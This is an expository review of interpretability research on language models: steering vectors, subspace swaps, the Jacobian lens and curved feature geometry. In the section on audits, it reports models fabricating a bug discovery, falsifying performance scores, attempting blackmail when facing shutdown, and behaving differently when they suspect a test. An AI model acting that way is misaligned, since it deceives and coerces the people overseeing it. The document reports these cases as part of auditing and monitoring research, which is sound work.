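The average effect of a steering vector can hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier research had found that steering worked well on some of these sets and badly on others. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun adds the letter of each answer to the prompt in turn and records the activation of Llama 2 7B Chat at that letter in layer 13. The steering vector for impatience, for example, is the average difference between the activations for the impatient and the patient answers over 250 questions.

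Braun tested the vector on 500 new questions, measuring how much it changed the matching answer's logit minus the other answer's. On some questions, the vector pushed the model toward the other answer. Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well a vector would work.

The first is how closely the individual differences agree with their average. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both averages lie along (1, 0). For the first behaviour, each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the average, so adding the average does roughly what changing the answer would have done. For the second, the cosine is only 0.32, so the average is a poor approximation of either difference. In Braun's data, higher cosines went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

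The second is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two sets' average readings divided by the typical spread within each set. With averages at 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, while a spread of 2 gives a separation of 1 and considerable overlap. Even when the sets overlap along the steering vector, a linear probe may tell them apart along another direction, so high probe accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work.

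Noise from too few examples is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The wording of the training prompts does not seem to be the main reason either. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

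Braun concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. This explanation fits the data, but the thesis tests only one model at one layer, and low agreement has other possible causes. A behaviour could follow a curve, or it could be a label for several unrelated things that the model represents separately. In practice the distinction may not matter much, because low agreement between a steering vector and the individual differences is a warning in either case, and checking it takes almost no extra computation once the vector is known.

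### Learning which subspace to swap

A difference of means requires two sets of text that differ in a known way. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead starts from a hypothesis about the steps of the model's computation and learns which subspace holds an intermediate result.

Take the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the hypothesis that the model first identifies the state. If a subspace holds the state, then swapping in that subspace's contents from a run with Oakland in place of Dallas should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The method writes the swap as

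h′ = Rᵀ[(I − P)Rh + PRs]

where h comes from the Dallas run and s from the Oakland run. R is a rotation, P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix. The formula rotates both activations, replaces the first k coordinates of one with those of the other, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts R until the swap produces the expected answers on many pairs of prompts, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures how often the swap gives the expected answer on new pairs.

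With the earlier numbers, let R have rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). R maps h = (2, 1) to (2, −1) and s = (−1, 2) to (1, 2). Replacing the first coordinate of Rh with that of Rs gives (1, −1). Rotating back gives (1.4, 0.2), the same result as the swap along d, since the rotation only chooses which subspace to swap.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that a successful swap can be misleading. Suppose a model stores a number x as the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate, because the first has no effect and the second is always zero.

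Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the x = 5 run, even though the third coordinate, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The direction combines the first coordinate, which varies with x but has no effect on the output, with the second, which can affect the output but is normally always 0. Because the two runs differ in the first coordinate, the swap writes a nonzero value into the second, which then changes the output in a way that never happens without the intervention.

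Distributed alignment search can find such directions because it rewards any subspace whose swap gives the right output. Makelov and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 small, in the John and Mary task, and in factual recall. Their test removes the part of the direction that later weights ignore and swaps only along what remains. In the example, what remains is (0, 1, 0). Both runs have a zero there, so the swap has no effect, which reveals the problem. Makelov and colleagues did not reject the method, and they also described a direction in the John and Mary task that agreed with earlier findings about the attention heads.

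In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations meet it too. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a swap should establish. The swap in the example succeeds as a way to control a variable, but it is misleading as evidence of how the model normally computes its output. More swaps of the same kind would not reveal this problem, because they work for every pair of values. Information from outside the experiment helps, such as which heads write to the subspace and which later components read from it.

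### Why the restriction to linear maps matters

Nothing in the idea of swapping an intermediate result requires a rotation. One could use any invertible function φ, linear or not, and compute

h′ = φ⁻¹[(I − P)φ(h) + Pφ(s)]

Some properties have no linear representation, which is a reason to allow a nonlinear φ. But Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that the method becomes meaningless if φ is unrestricted. Under fairly mild assumptions, they proved that for any network and any algorithm for the task, some φ makes the two match.

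The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If the activation differs for every input, φ can in effect identify the input and compute all the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can translate the new values into whatever activation makes the network output the expected answer. The search then succeeds because φ computes the variables, even if the network doesn't. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the John and Mary task with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

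Linearity is therefore a substantive constraint. If a rotation and a small subspace are enough to make the swaps work, the model must store the intermediate result in a fairly accessible form, whereas the success of an arbitrary φ is almost no evidence about how the model stores it. This doesn't prove that linear maps are the correct choice, because a rotation can miss a variable that the model stores on a curve, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check for either kind of map.

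### Directions for words the model might say

A different approach is to derive directions from the model's own tendency to produce words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, used the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer. A Jacobian for one prompt shows how a concept affects that particular text. To find the model's general disposition to mention a concept, they averaged over a thousand prompts, all token positions and all later positions:

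J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the unembedding by J gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of this vector with an activation estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce the token, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix. The J-lens agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and recovers more in earlier ones. The tuned lens tended to skip to the answer on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step.

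Averaging keeps the method linear but makes it an approximation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's J-lens vector is the direction in which a small step raises that token's score fastest, on average across contexts. In any one context, another direction may raise the score faster, and a large step may have a different effect from a small one. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens as a local linear approximation of the later layers. They break its readings down into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon, which suggests that the average over all later positions mostly reflects the nearer ones.

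Tokens outnumber dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together may span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that one can build by adding only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. This set is not a subspace, because the sum of two such activations can need 50 vectors. To find the J-space part of an activation, they search for the combination of a few J-lens vectors that best approximates the activation. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

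### What swaps in the J-space showed

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the coordinates are c = V⁺h, and the edited activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. The pseudoinverse matters because the vectors overlap. Suppose they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and h = (2.3, 0.4). The dot products with h are 2.3 and 1.7, which would suggest that both concepts are strongly present. But h is 2(1, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8), so the coordinates are 2 and 0.5. Exchanging them gives (1.7, 1.6).

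In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

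Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived concept vectors by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The table compares swaps of these parts in two experiments. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The other used 90 two-step questions.

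| What the swap exchanged | Named item in top five | Two-step answer as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the other vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part carried only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15% in the second, so a small share of the variance can evidently account for most of the effect on the output. The result for naming items follows partly from the method, which selects vectors for their effect on the model's output. The two-step result is more surprising because the swapped concept never appears in the output.

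Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space did not stop it from continuing the passage in Spanish or detecting an inserted French sentence. The swap did change its answer about which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the lens can display a concept that the model is not using for the task.

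Erasing had similar results. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where a few contents become available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

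However, the swaps often fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps of countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of question. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The lens has a vector only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that the model stores in another form. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the lens is responsible.

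Results from other models are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the original study's eleven families of experiments on three models and found that the families that succeeded differed between models. It links this pattern to how the models were trained rather than to their size. In a small test on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports 11 corrected answers from edits along J-lens vectors and none from control directions. The J-lens also beat the plain logit lens in all four cases where their results differed, but four cases are too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

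### Reading and steering models during audits

Developers have begun to use these methods to look for model behaviour that the output doesn't reveal. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model's text mentioned deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values. These readings help an auditor find the relevant part of a long transcript, but they do not show by themselves that the directions caused the behaviour.

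One experiment tested Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known scenario where the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. The researchers erased the vectors for 28 tokens of this kind and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit. With the edit, the share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

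An audit without this edit would have overstated how well the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. But the model still declined in the large majority of the edited runs, usually on ethical grounds, so suspicion was only one reason for its good behaviour.

Erasure can also show what a training method has changed. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to. On a test where the model had to report honestly on fabricated bugs, with no request to reflect, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Erasing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same erasure left the original model at 0.25, so general damage from the edit is unlikely to explain the rise. On a second test, about hidden deceptive instructions, the training lowered the score from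 0.38 to 0.05. Erasure raised it only to 0.23, and also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so the vectors explain only part of the improvement on this test.

Such readings are less dependable as detectors than the examples suggest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether J-lens readings at the start of the assistant's turn could predict when a specially trained model would output a marker of evaluation awareness. The score was the probability that a random case with the marker gets a higher reading than a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic's version of the readout scored a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.516 to 0.821.

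Gurnee and colleagues don't think the J-lens is enough for monitoring a model. The Spanish passage shows that a model can perform a task without using the J-space contents that describe the task. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space in the same way.

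## Features that need more than one direction

A single direction suits a feature that can only increase or decrease, such as how positive a film review is. The days of the week don't fit this pattern because they repeat, with Monday following Sunday. Several language models arrange them in a circle, and researchers disagree about whether this is evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The following table lists the different arrangements that researchers call "nonlinear."

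| Arrangement | Example | What linear readouts recover |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | Strength a, stored as a(1, 0) | The strength |
| Several dimensions | Latitude and longitude, stored as (x, y) | Both values, along two directions |
| A curve within a subspace | An angle θ, stored as (cos θ, sin θ) | The two coordinates, but not θ itself |
| No linear readout | The exclusive-or of x and y, when the activation is (x, y) | Nothing about the exclusive-or |

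In the third row, the activations lie on a curve within a plane. Papers usually call such a curve, or a curved surface, a manifold.

### The days of the week on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
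| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for day k and day 7 − k, such as Tuesday and Sunday, but the two coordinates together separate all seven days. Each day also has its own linear readout. For example, the dot product with Tuesday's point is 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and lower on the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday.

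A slightly tilted direction would also give the seven days different values, so a model could tell them apart along a line. But it couldn't do calendar arithmetic on that line with linear or affine maps, because the only affine map of a line that returns every day to its place when applied seven times is the identity, which leaves every day where it is.

On the circle, adding a fixed number of days is a rotation, which is a linear map. The matrix for adding three days has rows (−0.90, −0.43) and (0.43, −0.90). It sends Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78).

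Adding a variable number of days is harder. If the day has angle α and the number of days has angle β, the first coordinate of the answer is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Both terms multiply a coordinate of one activation by a coordinate of the other. A matrix can only add a contribution from the day to a contribution from the number, so it can't compute these products, just as it can't compute exclusive-or. The model needs a nonlinear step, such as an MLP layer.

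### Finding the circles and testing their use

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They first had to decide when a plane holds one feature rather than two. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with different breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because, under any rotation, each value of the first coordinate allows at most two values of the second.

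Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. An autoencoder needs many overlapping directions to cover a circle sparsely, so these directions should end up in the same group. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable features.

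One test of whether models use the circles for days and months has them complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have them without being able to do arithmetic with them.

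For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month to its point on a circle. They then moved this point to the position of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral 7B, they also tried other points in the circle's plane and found that a point's angle mostly determined the answer.

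The plane found with the autoencoder, without any labels for the days, also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, edits in this plane left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the map fitted to the task with those labels. The autoencoder's plane transferred better between layers. When both were applied at layer 6 without refitting, it still put the new answer's logit 2.32 above the old one's, while the fitted map had almost no effect.

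### Addition with circles and helices

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It places each number a on several circles, at (cos wa, sin wa), with a different frequency w for each circle. Its attention and MLP layers then form the products needed for cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). The unembedding gives each possible answer c the logit

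cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

This is a linear readout of the two coordinates for a + b, and it is highest when c is the correct answer. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. If w = 2π/113, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998 instead of 1. Changing w to 41 · 2π/113 lowers that score to −0.65, but other wrong answers then score nearly 1. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so summing over several frequencies separates it clearly from the rest.

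Large language models seem to represent ordinary numbers in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B arrange numbers along a helix when adding two-digit numbers. A simple helix places n at (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)). The first coordinate gives the number's size, and the other two give its last digit. For example, 47 and 57 are at the same point on the circle but 10 units apart along the axis. The helices in the language models combine circles of several periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add numbers by a method like that of the small transformer.

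A model that represents a concept as a circle may not use that circle for arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't add by rotating that circle. It treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a circle with period 12.

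This is compatible with the results from Engels and colleagues. Their edits change the month the model starts counting from, which shows that later layers use the month's position on the circle, but not that the model computes the answer by moving around the circle.

### A ring or seven separate points

A circle through the points for the seven weekdays also includes the positions between them, which the model may not use. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on" a day lay slightly towards the previous day, and the activation for "very late on" a day lay slightly towards the next. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along fitted curves and found that distances along the curves matched distances between the resulting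 output distributions. For the weekdays, the output changed smoothly.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the weekday circle more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the ring at layer 2, where many later layers could still process it. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which suggests that the earlier smooth result came partly from editing late in the model.

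They also reproduced the shift for times of day, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. When the model had to predict a train's departure time, moving the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a direction outside the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the edit's sign. The model therefore seems to store the time of day outside the ring.

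Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the angle of one of the two days but moved towards the centre. Its distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller when the prompt gave both days equal weight than when it named one with certainty.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

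The weekdays may be unusual, since no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. The sensitivity test is also indirect. It relies on earlier findings that activations from real inputs tend to lie where small changes have little effect, and the reason for this is still unclear. But the tests of time, uncertainty and web text support the same conclusion, so the weekdays are better described as seven points in a circle than as a continuous ring.

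### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to calculate how full the line is. It represents the line's current character count as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Each sparse dictionary feature responds to one stretch of the curve, overlapping with its neighbors, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations.

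Attention heads then "twist" the curves to compare the count with the line's width. As a simplified example, suppose the curves are circles and each character turns the activation by 3°, so a width of 80 is at 240° and a count of 75 is at 225°. If a head's QK circuit rotates the count by 15°, the two line up, and the attention score is highest when exactly five characters remain.

If the counts lay along a straight line, the score for a given width would be an affine function of the count, so it could only rise or fall steadily and could not peak at a match. Because the counts lie on a curve, a bilinear operation can detect when two numbers differ by a particular amount.

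*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open-weight models, also found dictionary features that are each most active around a particular position in the line. Automatically written labels for these features often missed their role in counting. Each feature is easy to misread on its own because its function depends on the other features in the family.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain more generally what distances on such curves mean. They prove that if the cosine between the activations for two nearby values of a feature falls as the distance between the values grows, then the curve and the feature have the same intrinsic geometry. One should therefore measure distances along the curve rather than straight across.

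| Days apart | Cosine | Straight distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

Only the distance along the circle is proportional to the number of days. This may also explain why models bend a simple sequence such as a character count through several dimensions. If the counts lay along a ray from the origin, the cosine between any two of them would be 1. Modell and colleagues quote Olah and Batson, who similarly suspected in 2024 that models embed curves in more complicated ways than their topology requires to get the distances right.

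Like other cosines and distances, these depend on the choice of coordinates, but the curve needs two dimensions whatever the choice.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A linear probe can still read the coordinates of a point on a circle. Csordás, Potts and colleagues described a stronger counterexample to the linear hypothesis in 2024. They trained GRUs to repeat a sequence of tokens. GRUs are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a single vector. The smallest networks used a different order of magnitude for each position in the sequence, rather than a different direction.

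Suppose each token is 1 or −1, and the network stores the first token plus a tenth of the second.

| First token | Second token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The sign of the activation gives the first token. The second token alternates as the activation increases, so no single threshold can recover it. A decoder has to read the first token, subtract it and then read the second from the remainder. Lee and colleagues compare the representation to an onion, because the tokens form concentric layers.

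The activation in this example is a weighted sum, as the linear hypothesis requires, but the size of a contribution does not measure how strongly a feature is present. Multiplying the second token's contribution by ten turns it into the contribution that the same token would make in first position. This example counts more heavily against the linear hypothesis than a circular feature does, because no subspace is reserved for the second position.

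This result comes from small GRUs, not transformers, and larger GRUs in the same study used linear representations. A transformer has less need to compress a sequence into one vector because it keeps a separate vector for each token.

### What the circles refute

The weekday circle refutes the strong hypothesis that every feature is a single direction. Whether it refutes the linear hypothesis as such depends on what one takes the hypothesis to require. Engels and colleagues divide it into the claim that each feature lies along a line and the claim that an activation is a sum of a few features. They reject only the first, and propose that

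x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ can have several coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ places them in a subspace nearly perpendicular to those of other features.

Chris Olah replied in 2024 that the hypothesis had never required features to be one-dimensional. In his view, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature's intensity scales its vector. The weekdays seem to meet the second condition, since Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius grows with a measure of intensity, making the full shape closer to a cone. The uncertain prompts from Gupta and colleagues also reduced the radius without changing the angle much. Engels and colleagues now agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

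So the disagreement about circles is mostly about the meaning of a word. It still matters in practice, because a probe or steering vector with one direction captures only part of a circle.

The weekdays could also fit the one-direction view as seven features whose directions overlap in a plane, like the three features in the triangle. If nothing meaningful lies between the days, this describes the activations just as well. But it doesn't explain why the directions follow the order of the week, or why editing the angle changes the answer in an orderly way. The case for a single curved feature is stronger for character counts, where neighbouring values blend together.

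Evidence that features don't combine by addition would be a more serious problem for Olah's version. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues report a possible example in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution, and its activations varied along one curve as the mean changed and along another as the standard deviation changed.

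If the features for the mean and standard deviation combined by addition, one could predict the activation when both change by adding the effects of changing each alone. These predictions did not match the actual activations. One could still defend the claim that features combine by addition by treating the mean and standard deviation as one two-dimensional feature. But if researchers merged every pair of features that failed to add, no result could disprove the claim.

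### Steering along curves

Adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off a curved representation. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the unit circle, but the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is (0.71, 0.71), which is still at distance 1. Braun suspected that curved representations explain some failures of steering vectors, and several papers from 2026 test whether following the curve works better.

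Sarfati and colleagues tried to change Llama's predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300 raised the predicted mean to 500 but made the standard deviation much too large. Moving along a smooth curve through the average activations for means between 300 and 700 kept the standard deviation close to 100.

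The comparison somewhat favours the curve, because the researchers fitted it to activations for the intermediate means, while the straight method used only the two ends. Still, it shows that a straight edit can change something it was meant to leave unchanged, and that other activations would have avoided this.

A linear probe that chose between nine values of the mean was right 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last, so its accuracy did not reveal that the representation was curved. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Each part of the curve has a direction that reads out the mean well, but no single direction works equally well along the whole curve.

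In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested curved steering on behaviours and traits that have no obvious numerical scale. Their method, polynomial kernel PCA, describes each activation by its coordinates and their products. It finds the main directions of variation in this larger space, moves the activation in a straight line there, and converts the result back to an ordinary activation. The path in the original space can then curve, and the edit can differ between activations.

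They compared this method with adding a difference of means. For the first four rows of the table, the model chose between two answers, and the values are percentage-point increases in the probability of the target answer. For the other four, a language model graded open-ended text, and the values are increases in a score out of 100.

| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
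|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons with two answers. Of the eight comparisons on open-ended text, straight steering did better in four, curved steering in three, and one was a tie. The abstract's claim that the curved method "consistently outperforms" the straight one is therefore too strong. The straight baseline may also be weak, because AxBench found that a trained direction can steer considerably better than a difference of means.

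Raval and colleagues also measured curvature directly, but their results are hard to interpret. They trained small networks to compress the activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But if the network that turns the coordinates back into activations doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface.

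Another of their findings suggests a different explanation for the successes. They divided the activations for one behaviour into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, and most were far from the overall average. The curved method may work better on such behaviours because it adapts its edit to the starting activation, whether or not the activations lie on a smooth curve. Using a separate straight vector for each cluster might provide some of the same benefit.
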